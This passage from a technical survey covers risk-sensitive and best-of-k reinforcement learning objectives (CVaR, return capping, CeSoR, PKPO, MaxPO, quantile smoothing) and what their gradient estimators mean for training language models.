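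In this set-up, the average reward has a gradient of −1 and the 20% CVaR has one of about −3.0. The expected lowest of five rewards has a gradient of about −2.5, so k = 5 captures most of the difference. Parmas and colleagues found that raising k further reduced the bias but increased the variance. A trainer with few rollouts may therefore do better with a small k, even though it optimises a slightly different objective. Parmas and colleagues suggest that smaller k and smoother weights can stabilise training, though this one-dimensional test measured gradients and didn't train a policy.

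Levy and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models. One of their estimators avoids the bias of small batches, but its higher variance made it perform worse than the biased estimator with a well-chosen batch size and learning rate.

### When noise harms training

Noise that is independent from step to step partly cancels. Suppose a trainer replaces one long step with 23 steps of 1/23 the length, each based on a fresh batch. If the gradient barely changes over those steps, the total movement and its noise are the same as for one long step with a batch 23 times as large. Smaller steps and larger batches can therefore both offset the variance in the Gaussian example, but either one takes 23 times as many rollouts.

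Taking more steps of a constant size doesn't remove the error caused by gradient variance. Greenberg and colleagues cite a convergence bound with two terms. One term shrinks as the number of steps grows, but the other is proportional to the gradient variance and stays the same. After enough steps, the policy stops improving and moves around at random near a good solution.

Bias in the gradient doesn't average out, however small the steps are. The convergence proof by Tamar and colleagues, which Greenberg and colleagues use, sets three conditions on the step sizes. Their sum must be infinite, so that the policy can travel any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. The sum of each step size times the bias at that step must also be finite. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the first two conditions, but fail the third if the bias is constant.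 *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) therefore concludes that the batch size can't stay fixed, and increases it as a power of the step number. With a fixed group size, the policy may settle at a slightly wrong solution.

High variance is most harmful when the steps are too large for the noise. In a model with many weights, an estimated gradient with relative variance v has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + v) with the true gradient. At v = 9 this is about 0.3, so most of each step is noise. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* cites earlier work that identifies this misalignment as a cause of failed training.

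The paper also compares methods on three simulated control tasks, where the probability of exceeding a cost limit had to stay below 2%. One method used a CVaR constraint, and another, Canary, used the mean and variance of the costs of all episodes. In the second half of training, the probability fluctuated 12 times as much with the CVaR method as with Canary on one task, twice as much on another, and about equally on the third. Variance explains only part of this difference, because Canary is also more conservative. On the first task it kept the probability at 0.2%, compared with 3.8% for the CVaR method, and a probability that close to zero has less room to fluctuate. Being more conservative also reduced Canary's reward on all three tasks.

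Greenberg and colleagues trained an agent to follow another car by optimizing CVaR at α = 1%. Each step used 400 episodes, of which at most three had any weight. The agent didn't learn to drive reasonably, and its CVaR was worse than that of an agent trained on average return. Luo and colleagues also saw the standard CVaR gradient fail on some simulated robot tasks. High variance is a plausible cause in both cases, but ignored successes and flat tails could produce the same failures, and neither experiment separates these causes.

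## Remedies from risk-averse reinforcement learning

Several methods for optimising CVaR in control tasks, such as driving a car or landing a simulated spacecraft, use more of each batch by letting episodes above the cutoff influence the policy. Each method depends on a feature of the task that language-model training may lack.

### CeSoR: a falling risk level and harder conditions

CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), from Greenberg and colleagues, begins training at α = 1, where every episode counts. The working risk level α′ then falls in a straight line:

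α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) m/(0.8M)),

where m is the current step and M the total number of steps. The last 20% of steps use the target α. While α′ is close to 1, identical bad episodes rarely fill the whole region below the cutoff, so the optimiser also sees successful ones.

Gradually lowering α′ (annealing) wasn't enough in the Guarded Maze. With α′ near 1, the objective is close to the average return, which favours the short route past the guard. By the time α′ was low enough to penalise that route, the agent had stopped taking the long one and had no examples of it to learn from. Mead and colleagues object more generally that annealing can leave a policy stuck at the risk-neutral optimum, the best policy for average return.

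CeSoR therefore makes the conditions harder while α′ is still high. To do this, it must control some of the environment's randomness. In the maze, the sampler controls the probability that a guard is present and the guard's average charge, which start at their true values of 20% and 32 points. After each batch, it refits both numbers to roughly the worst 20% of episodes, so the next batch has more guards and higher charges. This is a version of the cross-entropy method, an established technique for sampling rare events.

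To correct for the change, the trainer multiplies each episode's gradient term by an importance weight, which is the true probability of the episode's conditions divided by their probability under the sampler. Suppose the sampler has raised the guard's probability from 20% to 60%, and a guard is present in all of the worst 5% of episodes. Out of 400 episodes, about 60 instead of 20 come from that tail, each with a weight of 1/3. The expected gradient is the same, but the trainer estimates it from three times as many tail episodes.

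Greenberg and colleagues credit the sampler with keeping the agent cautious while α′ is high. Exact weights would prevent this, because they would leave the expected gradient unchanged, and it would still favour the short route. But CeSoR clips the weights to between 1/5 and 5. If the sampler has raised the average charge to 100 points, an episode with a charge of 200 should have a weight of about 0.015. Clipping raises the weight to 0.2, so such episodes count about 13 times as much as they should. This bias probably helps explain why CeSoR found the long route when annealing alone didn't. The sampler without annealing also failed, because the optimiser still never used the successful episodes.

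In the car-following task, the sampler controls how often the leading car turns or brakes hard. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines', and it avoided the rare collisions of the agent trained on average return. In another task, an agent rents servers to handle user requests, and traffic suddenly peaks about once in 72 episodes. At α = 1%, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than with average-return training and 17% lower than with the standard CVaR gradient. Its average cost was 7% higher than with average-return training but 33% lower than with the standard CVaR gradient, whose agent kept eight servers running at all times.

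Luo and colleagues object that many tasks don't give the trainer this kind of control. The sampler also stops helping once the conditions it controls no longer affect the outcome. In the maze, it drifted back to the true settings after the agent learned to avoid the guard.

### Return capping

Return capping needs no control over the environment. It maximises the average of min(R, C), where C is the cap. Mead and colleagues' proof that this can match CVaR splits the average at α, with q(u) as a policy's u-quantile:

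E[min(R, C)] = ∫₀^α min(q(u), C) du + ∫_α^1 min(q(u), C) du.

The integral from 0 to α can't exceed α times the highest achievable CVaR, and the integral from α to 1 can't exceed (1 − α)C. If C is the α-quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy, that policy reaches both limits. Any other policy that maximises the capped average must reach them too, so it is also CVaR-optimal.

The wrong cap can reverse the ranking of two policies or make them tie. Suppose α is 20%, policy A always earns 5, and policy B earns 0 in 20% of episodes and 10 in the rest. A has the better CVaR, 5 against 0. With the correct cap of 5, A averages 5 and B averages 4. With a cap of 8, A still averages 5 but B averages 6.4, so training favors B. A cap of 3 still ranks A above B, but A and a policy that always earns 4 both average 3.

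Nobody knows the correct cap in advance, so the trainer moves C gradually towards the current policy's α-quantile. If training starts from policy B, this would move the cap towards 0, where A and B look the same. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap. The CVaR of any policy is a valid minimum, because it can't exceed the α-quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy. They usually choose a value slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, and assume this is still low enough to be valid.

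They tested the method on a harder version of the maze, without the 32-point limit on step penalties. Return capping found the long route in all six runs. A version of PPO that uses only the worst episodes found it in two, and the standard CVaR gradient never reached the goal.

The minimum cap had a large effect on these results. Setting it to the theoretically correct value worked best in a betting game and a route-planning task, but worst in two versions of the maze, where the agent settled on the short route. Mead and colleagues suggest that a lower cap makes the agent indifferent to the length of its path at first, which leaves time to discover the long one. The equivalence proof identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the do-nothing minimum didn't work reliably. Setting the minimum to the CVaR of an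 agent already trained on average return did work, but training that agent took another 400,000 environment steps.

### Mixture policies

Luo and colleagues assume that an agent needs to be cautious only in some states. A driver on an empty road, for example, can simply follow it. They combine two policies:

π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a|s),

where πⁿ is risk-neutral, π′ is adjustable, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. A separate algorithm trains πⁿ on all stored episodes, so good episodes still contribute. The risk-neutral part also raises returns early in training, which makes a flat tail less likely.

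The assumption fits the maze well. Most actions on the long route match those of the risk-neutral policy, and after training w was high only near the start. The mixture also worked on two simulated walking robots whose rewards were noisy on one side of the starting point. The robots learned to walk away from that side, while those trained with the standard CVaR gradient stayed near the start. In the car-following task, the mixture did slightly worse than CeSoR but needed no control over the leading car.

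In Luo and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, landing on the right adds random points that average zero, so a cautious agent can land on the left without lowering its average return. The mixture learned to prefer the left. Mead and colleagues made the two policies conflict by adding a further 70 points for landing on the right, so that landing there has the higher average return but landing on the left has the better CVaR. In that version, the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

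That test may underrate the method, though. Mead and colleagues used a risk-neutral policy trained beforehand, and Luo and colleagues had already found that a frozen, pre-trained policy often gives poor results. They suspect that such a policy has seen too few states near the cautious path to act well there.

### Predictions at every step

*Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) weights the cost of each step by the probability, predicted at that step, that the episode will end in the tail, rather than keeping or dropping whole episodes. Two episodes that are identical up to some step have the same weights up to that step, even if only one ends badly. The 0-or-1 tail indicator averages to this probability over all possible continuations, so the expected weighted cost is the same as with a cutoff.

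A small model learns to predict the probabilities from the current state and the cost so far. These inputs are sufficient if the policy acts only on the current state. The equivalence also requires that the total cost has zero probability of exactly equaling the cutoff η. Otherwise, the error can be as large as |η| times that probability.

In a version of blackjack with α = 10%, the weighting reduced gradient variance from 97 to 34 at the best policy for average return, and from 25 to 7 at the best policy for CVaR. Kim and Min prove that weighting makes each cost term less noisy, but not that it always reduces the variance of the whole gradient. Their method also earned the highest cumulative return in a test on historical stock prices, but this is weak evidence about risk because the objective gave CVaR only a tenth of the weight of the average. *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min,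 2026) extends the idea to methods that learn the value of each action.

Luo and Delage maximise

(1 − ω) CVaR + ω × (average of the quantiles from level 0 to α).

CVaR is the average of those quantiles, so both terms have the same value. The parameter ω only determines how much the update relies on each gradient estimator. The quantile term uses the network's predictions of the remaining return.

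Suppose the network predicts a 5% chance that an episode will earn less than 10 in total. The agent earns 3 on its first step and reaches a state where the network predicts a 12% chance of earning less than the remaining 7. The chance of missing the target has risen from 5% to 12%, so in the simplest form of the method the action's advantage is −0.07. The next action's advantage is measured from 12%.

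Luo and Delage haven't shown that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy. Gradually reducing ω to zero would restore the convergence properties of the standard CVaR gradient. They compared their method with four others, using only 20 episodes per update and 10 runs per task:

| Method | Maze (α = 10%) | Lunar Lander (α = 20%) | Balancing a pendulum (α = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
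| Standard CVaR gradient | Failed | Slow to learn | Slow, but avoided the noisy region |
| Predictive CVaR | Early progress, then failed | Failed | High return, but often entered the noisy region |
| Return capping | High return, but not always the long route | High return, but not consistently on the safe side | High return, but often entered the noisy region |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than the standard gradient | Faster than the standard gradient |
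| Quantile gradients | Quickly and reliably found the long route | Highest return, nearly always on the safe side | High return and avoided the noisy region |

Luo and Delage ran their own implementations, without the clipped updates that Mead and colleagues used for return capping. That could explain why capping was less reliable in their experiments. Luo and Delage left out CeSoR because it requires control over the environment.

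Jeong and Hong later tested the same five methods on 24 option-exercise problems, and their own method had the highest average CVaR. It lowers α gradually from 1, as CeSoR does, but has no sampler for harder conditions. It also uses rewards from stopping times that the policy didn't choose, so the result doesn't show how much annealing α helped. New methods usually do best in their inventors' own tests, so these comparisons don't establish a general ranking.

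### What carries over to language models

In the maze, the route with the best average return has a poor tail because the guard appears at random. When a verifier scores answers to a fixed prompt, though, the same answer always gets the same reward, so a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer maximises both the average reward and CVaR at every α. This weakens the objection that annealing leads to the wrong optimum. The two objectives can still conflict when a penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy spread over many answers, or when prompts compete for the same weights. Simulated users and unreliable software tools also bring back environmental randomness, and a trainer may be able to control that randomness much as CeSoR does.

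For single answers, the main condition a trainer can control is the prompt. Suppose hostile prompts make up 5% of normal use and cause all the worst outcomes. If the trainer makes half of the training prompts hostile, each hostile prompt gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each of the others gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The batch then contains ten times as many rollouts from hostile prompts, and the objective is unchanged. The weights are exact because the trainer chooses the prompt probabilities. But this helps only with the tail across prompts, because the randomness within a prompt comes from the model's own sampling.

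*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* also shifts training towards harder prompts, but without correcting back to the original distribution. It groups prompts by how often at least one of eight rollouts is correct and scales up the advantages in groups with high losses, which shifts the objective towards the worst group. The method can't help when all of a prompt's rollouts are wrong. On three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it improved pass@8 by 9% to 13% relative to GRPO.

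A separate method in the same paper is closer to CeSoR's sampler, because it collects more data where the gradient is noisy. It varies the number of rollouts per prompt within a fixed average budget. The ideal number is proportional to the square root of the variance, so a prompt with four times the variance should get twice as many rollouts. The method improved pass@8 by 9% to 11%. But pass@8 depends on the best of eight answers, so neither result is good evidence about the worst answers.

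Annealing is easy to add to language-model training, and Chaudhary and colleagues already use a risk schedule in RLHF. But annealing doesn't solve the problem of small groups. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a separate cutoff for each prompt and a target α of 5%, CeSoR's schedule would leave no gradient for the last 21% of training. With right-or-wrong rewards, lowering α′ also removes the hardest prompts first. By α′ = 0.5, it has removed those the model gets wrong more than half the time.

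Return capping requires only a list of rewards, so it works with the continuous scores of a reward model. A single cap for all prompts targets the tail across prompts. Targeting the tail within each prompt requires a separate cap per prompt, and a moving average is hard to maintain for a prompt that appears only a few times in training. With right-or-wrong rewards, a positive minimum cap would keep the gradient from vanishing, but it would only rescale the rewards, turning the method into average-reward training.

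A mixture policy would have to run both models for every token, but its assumption is plausible for text, where a few decisions may determine whether an answer is harmful.

Predictive CVaR loses its advantage when the only reward arrives at the end of the answer. By then the outcome is known, so the predicted probability is 0 or 1 and the method again applies a cutoff to whole answers. Quantile gradients could still give each token its own signal, because the network can predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This would require training the kind of value network that GRPO was designed to avoid.

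## Baselines for best-of-k objectives

A trainer can build a baseline for a best-of-k objective from the other rewards in a sample's group, without a value network or control over the environment. The choice of baseline affects how noisy the gradient is and how many groups contribute to it.

### The gradient of pass@k and best-of-k

As noted earlier, the gradient of pass@k is that of the success probability p, multiplied by a weight that favours hard prompts:

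∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) calls the factor (1 − p)^(k−1) Fail@(k−1). This is the probability that k − 1 other rollouts all fail, which is the only case in which a correct rollout changes the outcome.

Graded rewards have no single p, so the derivation starts from the set of k rollouts. The probability of drawing a particular set is the product of the rollouts' probabilities, and the gradient of its logarithm is a sum:

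∇best-of-k = E[max(R₁, …, R_k) × Σ ∇log π(yᵢ|x)].

This formula credits every rollout in the set with the maximum reward, including rollouts that did not produce it. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the variance of the estimate therefore grows in proportion to k instead of shrinking as 1/k.

Suppose the one-parameter policy from the background section has one correct and one wrong answer, each equally likely, so that ∇log π is +0.5 for the correct answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. With k = 8, the gradient of p is 0.25 and its weight is 0.0625, so the true gradient of pass@8 is about 0.016. In 255 of 256 groups the maximum reward is 1, and the estimate is the number of correct answers minus 4, which is almost unrelated to pass@8. The estimate's standard deviation is 1.4, nearly 90 times the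 true gradient.

### Subtracting the best of the others

Tang and colleagues reduce each rollout's credit by the maximum of the other k − 1 rewards. The expected gradient stays the same because that maximum doesn't depend on the rollout. Only the best rollout keeps a nonzero advantage, equal to the gap between the best and second-best rewards. In the example, this lowers the variance from 1.9 to 0.0076, a factor of 256.

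*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on modular code generation, makes a similar comparison for objectives that depend on the share of correct rollouts. With a leave-one-out baseline, the estimate becomes deterministic as the group grows.

When answers tie for the highest reward, the group has no gradient. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group therefore has a gradient only if exactly one answer is correct. If each of k answers is correct with probability p, this happens with probability kp(1 − p)^(k−1), which peaks at p = 1/k and reaches only 39% for k = 8. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, add that wrong answers never get a negative advantage, so the method changes both the focus on hard prompts and the balance between rewarding successes and punishing failures.

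Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, accept some bias to get a denser signal. If m of the k answers are correct, they pick one of those at random and give it an advantage of 1 − m/k, so every group with both correct and wrong answers contributes. They train five adapters on one model, each supplying one answer. On Sudoku puzzles, this baseline worked better than leave-one-out.

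With a single policy, their rule would give a prompt an expected weight of q + q² + … + q^(k−1), where q = 1 − p. This is the sum of the weights for pass@2 through pass@k, each divided by its number of attempts. For k = 5 and p = 0.5, the weight is 0.94, compared with 0.31 for pass@5, so the rule emphasizes prompts of medium difficulty more than pass@5 does.

### Averaging over all subsets

Tang and colleagues' estimator uses exactly k rollouts. Walder and Karkhanis's method, PKPO, samples a larger group of N rollouts and averages the same estimator over every subset of size k. Each subset gives an unbiased estimate, so the average is also unbiased, and it is less noisy. By sorting the rewards, PKPO can calculate how often each reward is a subset's maximum without listing the subsets, so computing time grows only as N log N.

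The expected improvement of rollout i, sᵢ, is the average difference between its reward and the best reward among k − 1 others drawn at random from its group, with negative differences set to zero. The rollout's advantage is (k/N) sᵢ.

Choosing k below N also makes ties less damaging. The table shows how many groups of eight have a nonzero gradient when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

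| Probability of a correct answer | Pass@8, best minus second best | Pass@4, averaged over subsets | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| 12.5% | 39% | 66% | 66% |
| 50% | 3% | 85% | 99% |
| 90% | under 0.001% | 4% | 57% |

Part of the difference comes from the objective, since pass@4 gives more weight to prompts of medium difficulty than pass@8 does. But on hard prompts, the subset average recovers nearly every group that average-reward training could use.

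Walder and Karkhanis tested PKPO on the MATH benchmark. With k = 8, PKPO gave Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) a pass@16 of 48.4%, compared with 44.8% for Tang and colleagues' estimator and 42.6% for ordinary training. For Llama 3.1 (8 billion), the figures were 61.9%, 58.6% and 56.8%. Both pass@k methods had a lower pass@1 than ordinary training.

PKPO's advantages are never negative. This is consistent with the claim that its gradient is unbiased, because adding a constant to every advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so an advantage of zero has no special meaning. Wrong answers still become less probable on average, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the correct answers gain. A positive average advantage does add noise, because each update raises the probability of the answers that happened to be sampled at the expense of equally good answers that weren't.

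### The leave-two-out baseline

Subtracting the mean score of the other N − 1 rollouts, as RLOO does with rewards, gives correct rollouts too much credit, because each rollout is one of the rivals used to score the others. With rewards (0, 0, 1, 1) and k = 2, for example, each correct answer scores 2/3 instead of 1 because one of its three possible rivals is also correct. Each correct rollout therefore lowers the other's score, which lowers the baseline subtracted from its own score.

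For k = 2 and right-or-wrong rewards, the expected weight on a prompt becomes

((N − 2)/(N − 1)) × 2(1 − p) + 2/(N − 1),

where the correct weight is 2(1 − p). The second term is a dose of average-reward training. With N = 8 and p = 0.95, the weight is 0.37 instead of 0.10. Takashiro and colleagues saw this bias in a simulated choice among 100 actions. As they averaged more and more batches, the error of the leave-one-out version stayed roughly constant, while the errors of PKPO and their own method, MaxPO, kept shrinking.

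To compute the baseline for rollout i, MaxPO removes i from the group and scores each remaining rollout by its expected improvement over k − 1 of the rest. It then subtracts the average of these scores from rollout i's score. The baseline is called leave-two-out because each score in it excludes both i and the rollout being scored. The group must contain at least k + 1 rollouts.

For the rewards (0, 0, 0, 1) and k = 2, the expected-improvement scores are (0, 0, 0, 1). Removing a wrong answer leaves (0, 0, 1), whose scores average 1/3, and removing the correct one leaves (0, 0, 0), whose scores average 0. Subtracting these averages from the scores of the removed answers gives the centred advantages (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3, 1).

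Takashiro and colleagues prove that the result always equals the expected best-of-k of sets that contain the rollout, minus the expected best-of-k of sets drawn from the others:

| Quantity | Each wrong answer | The correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected best of a pair that includes the rollout (u) | 1/3 | 1 |
| Expected reward of its partner in that pair (w) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Expected best of a pair drawn from the other three (v) | 2/3 | 0 |
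| PKPO score, u − w | 0 | 1 |
| MaxPO advantage, u − v | −1/3 | 1 |

The sums of u and v over the group are equal because, after scaling, every pair counts equally often in both. The advantages therefore sum to zero in every group, not just on average.

Tang and colleagues had already tried a centred version, which subtracts the mean of the k advantages. They describe it as biased because it optimises a mixture of the best and second-best rewards. That mixture is the expected best of k − 1 rollouts, and their update is algebraically identical to MaxPO's for best-of-(k−1) with a group of k. The bias therefore amounts to optimising best-of-(k−1) instead of best-of-k.

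### How much centring helps

Centring doesn't always reduce variance. For the one-weight policy with p = 0.5, N = 4 and k = 2, MaxPO's variance is four times PKPO's. One reason is that MaxPO gives no gradient for the rewards (0, 1, 1, 1), while PKPO gives each correct answer a score of 1/3. MaxPO compensates with larger updates from groups with one correct answer.

A language model has many possible answers, though, and their log-probability gradients point in many directions. If those gradients are roughly orthogonal and equally long, the noise is proportional to the sum of squared advantages. With N = 8 and k = 2, this gives:

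| Probability of a correct answer | MaxPO's noise relative to PKPO's |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.13 |

Centring should help most on prompts that the model usually solves, where PKPO gives many correct answers a similar positive score. Takashiro and colleagues' simulations fit this in one respect, because the benefit grew as they raised the number of actions from 10 to 1,000. The benefit was smaller when k was close to the group size, because few rollouts remained for computing the baseline.

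They then trained two language models with k = 2 and eight rollouts per problem. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gradient variance was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO at the end of training, across three seeds. They estimated the variance from the Adam optimiser's running averages of each gradient component and of its square, subtracting the square of the first average from the second. This estimate also picks up changes in the gradient over time, and by the end of training the two methods are updating different models.

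A reduction of this size is still plausible. The training problems for Llama came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the easiest level of MATH. If the model solved about 80% of them, the rough calculation above would predict a reduction of 76%.

The gains in accuracy are smaller. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 1,024 answers sampled per problem.

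| Pass@256 | GRPO | PKPO | MaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.3% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 62.1% | 63.5% | 65.0% |

The improvements over PKPO are 3.7 and 1.5 percentage points, or 5.2% and 2.4% in relative terms. Takashiro and colleagues do not report the number of seeds for these scores, so the Llama gain in particular could be partly chance. The Qwen gain is more convincing because MaxPO beat PKPO on all five benchmarks. Lower variance is a likely cause. Another possible cause is that MaxPO directly lowers the probability of wrong answers, which can affect results under clipping even when the expected gradients are equal.

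### Advantage shaping

Some methods skip the derivation and adjust GRPO's advantages by hand, for instance by multiplying them by a larger number on hard prompts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how to find the objective that such a method really optimises. Averaged over correct answers, ∇log π is ∇p/p, and averaged over wrong ones it is −∇p/(1 − p). If correct answers have the advantage A⁺ and wrong ones A⁻, the expected update in a very large group is therefore

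p A⁺ × ∇p/p − (1 − p) A⁻ × ∇p/(1 − p) = (A⁺ − A⁻) ∇p.

The expected gradient depends only on the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect samples. A method whose gap is F′(p) performs gradient ascent on F(p). In PKPO and MaxPO the gap is proportional to (1 − p)^(k−1), so both optimize pass@k. They differ only in the baseline, which shifts both advantages by the same amount.

In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the objective becomes 2 arcsin(√p). A pass@k version of GRPO by Chen and colleagues divides by the standard deviation of the pass@k reward, which leads to (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k). Takashiro and colleagues show that, before this division, its advantages are MaxPO's times a constant. Both transformed objectives still reach their maximum at p = 1, but they distribute effort differently over prompts:

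| Probability of a correct answer | Average reward | Average reward, divided by standard deviation | Pass@4 | Pass@4, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 3.88 | 4.99 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.92 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

For average reward, the division adds weight to very hard and very easy prompts. For pass@4, it reduces the extra weight on hard prompts. A prompt with p = 0.1 has 729 times the weight of one with p = 0.9 under plain pass@4, but only 15 times after the division. Within a single prompt, the division rescales all advantages equally, so it changes the size of that prompt's update but not its direction.

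These objectives describe very large groups. In a group of eight, the observed success rate is a rough estimate of p, and it depends on the same rollouts whose gradients it multiplies. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) multiplies GRPO's normalised advantages by the pass@k weight, k(1 − p)^(k−1), with p estimated from the whole group. This estimate biases the gradient, and because the method keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its objective isn't exactly pass@k even in a large group.

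Thrampoulidis and colleagues remove both problems by estimating Fail@(k−1) from the other N − 1 rollouts and using RLOO's advantages without the division. For the rewards (0, 0, 0, 1) and k = 2, this gives (−2/9, −2/9, −2/9, 1). The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased but not centred, and it falls between PKPO and MaxPO.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues also analyse the common trick of multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − p. The resulting objective is arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so it acts as a bonus for prompts on which the model's success is still uncertain.

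### A baseline that leaves most answers unused

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) keeps the average-reward objective but replaces GRPO's group-mean baseline with a quantile of the group's rewards, usually the 40% quantile. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. On harder prompts, where at most 60% of the answers are correct, the 40% quantile is 0, so correct answers get a positive advantage and wrong ones get zero. On easier prompts, it is 1, so wrong answers get a negative advantage and correct ones get zero.

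Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The baseline is 0, so the 12 wrong answers have zero advantage and go unused. If 13 are correct, the baseline is 1 and the 13 correct answers go unused. At least 40% of every group has zero advantage, and the share was about 80% in Wu and colleagues' training runs.

This waste differs from the kind that affects CVaR or Tang and colleagues' estimator. Under Tang and colleagues' baseline, if a group of k contains two correct answers, correct and wrong answers get the same advantage, and the model learns nothing from the group. The quantile baseline shifts both advantages by the same amount, so the difference between them remains. Every group with both correct and wrong answers still has a gradient, and in a large group the objective is the same as GRPO's.

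Wu and colleagues added the quantile baseline to four existing training recipes and tested each on three mathematics competitions. Pass@1 rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons and fell by less than one percentage point in the other two. Pass@16 rose in nine, stayed the same in two and fell in one. The largest gain came on the 2024 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems, where pass@1 for Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 39.7% to 48.2%.

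So a trainer can give 80% of answers zero advantage without hurting accuracy, provided the remaining ones preserve the contrast between right and wrong. Lower variance probably doesn't explain the gains, because the quantile baseline is noisier than the mean baseline. Its sum of squared advantages is 25% higher when 20% of the answers are correct and 150% higher when 60% are.

Wu and colleagues instead credit better control of the policy's entropy, the variety of its answers, and their ablations support this. When loose clipping let entropy grow too fast, ignoring wrong answers on hard prompts produced nearly all of the benefit. With tighter clipping, where entropy tended to collapse, ignoring correct answers on easy prompts mattered more.

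## Smoothing the cutoff with rank weights and soft quantiles

Unlike a better baseline, smoothing the cutoff changes the objective slightly. A rollout's weight varies gradually with its reward or rank instead of dropping to zero at a cutoff. More rollouts then contribute to the gradient, but it is no longer exactly the gradient of the original quantile, CVaR or best-of-k objective.

### Why quantiles are hard to optimise

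The quantile is the most fragile of these objectives. Suppose a policy earns 0 with probability w and 10 otherwise. Its 20% quantile is 10 when w is 19.9% and 0 when w is 20.1%. Elsewhere, a small change in w doesn't change the quantile. Binary rewards always behave this way, so the gradient of their quantile is zero almost everywhere.

Continuous rewards do have a useful quantile gradient. If F is the cumulative distribution of the reward and f its density, F equals α at the quantile q. Differentiating both sides gives

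∇q = −∇F(r)/f(r), evaluated at r = q.

The trainer now needs the density at a single point, and few rollouts land near it. In the earlier Gaussian example, a group of 64 rollouts has an average of about three within 0.25 of the 5% quantile.

Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, avoid estimating the density. Because the density is never negative, −∇F points in the same direction as ∇q, so their method follows −∇F while keeping a running estimate of q. This works for a single reward distribution. With many prompts, each has its own density, so leaving it out changes how much weight each prompt gets.

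The weights in this method also jump at the cutoff. A rollout at or below the cutoff gets −1 and one above it gets 0, so a tiny change in a reward model's score can move a rollout from one weight to the other. CVaR is less sensitive to such changes because its weight, R − q̂, shrinks to zero as the reward approaches the cutoff. But the cutoff still depends on one rollout. With the ten rewards used earlier and α = 20%, raising the second-lowest reward from 2 to 4 triples the weight on the worst rollout.

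In *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization*, Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2025) studied a broad family of objectives that are weighted averages of quantiles. If the weighting is smooth, the gradient can be computed without the density, and their error bound shrinks as t^(−2/3) after t steps. Their method for weightings with jumps, such as a single quantile, has to estimate the density, and its bound shrinks as t^(−4/7). Reducing the bound tenfold takes about 32 times as many steps for smooth weightings and 56 times as many for those with jumps.

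### Averaging quantiles over a band

Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, replace the τ-quantile with an average of the quantiles just below it:

smoothed quantile = (1/β) ∫ Q(u) du, for u from τ − β to τ.

Here Q(u) is the u-quantile and β is the width of the band. For the ten rewards and τ = 30%, the exact quantile is 4. The smoothed quantile is also 4 with a width of 10%, but it falls to 3 with a width of 20% and 2.33 with a width of 30%. At a width of 30%, the band covers the whole tail, so the smoothed quantile is the CVaR at 30%.

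For the policy that earns 0 or 10, smoothing with a width of β = 5% makes the 20% quantile fall linearly from 10 to 0 as w rises from 15% to 20%, instead of jumping. Misjudging w by one percentage point then changes the value by at most 2, rather than 10. In general, this sensitivity is proportional to 1/β.

Averaging the quantile gradient over the band also makes the density cancel:

gradient = (1/β) E[(clip(R) − Q(τ)) ∇log π],

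where clip(R) moves any reward outside the band to the band's nearest edge. A rollout's weight now changes gradually across the band. At β = τ there is no lower edge, and the formula becomes the CVaR gradient with capped rewards.

A wider band doesn't always reduce variance, though. In the Gaussian example at the 5% level, the exact quantile gradient has a variance of about 20 per rollout if the density is known, compared with 45 for CVaR. The wider band reaches further into the tail, where rollouts are rarer. Smoothing does remove the need to estimate a density, along with the resulting estimation errors.

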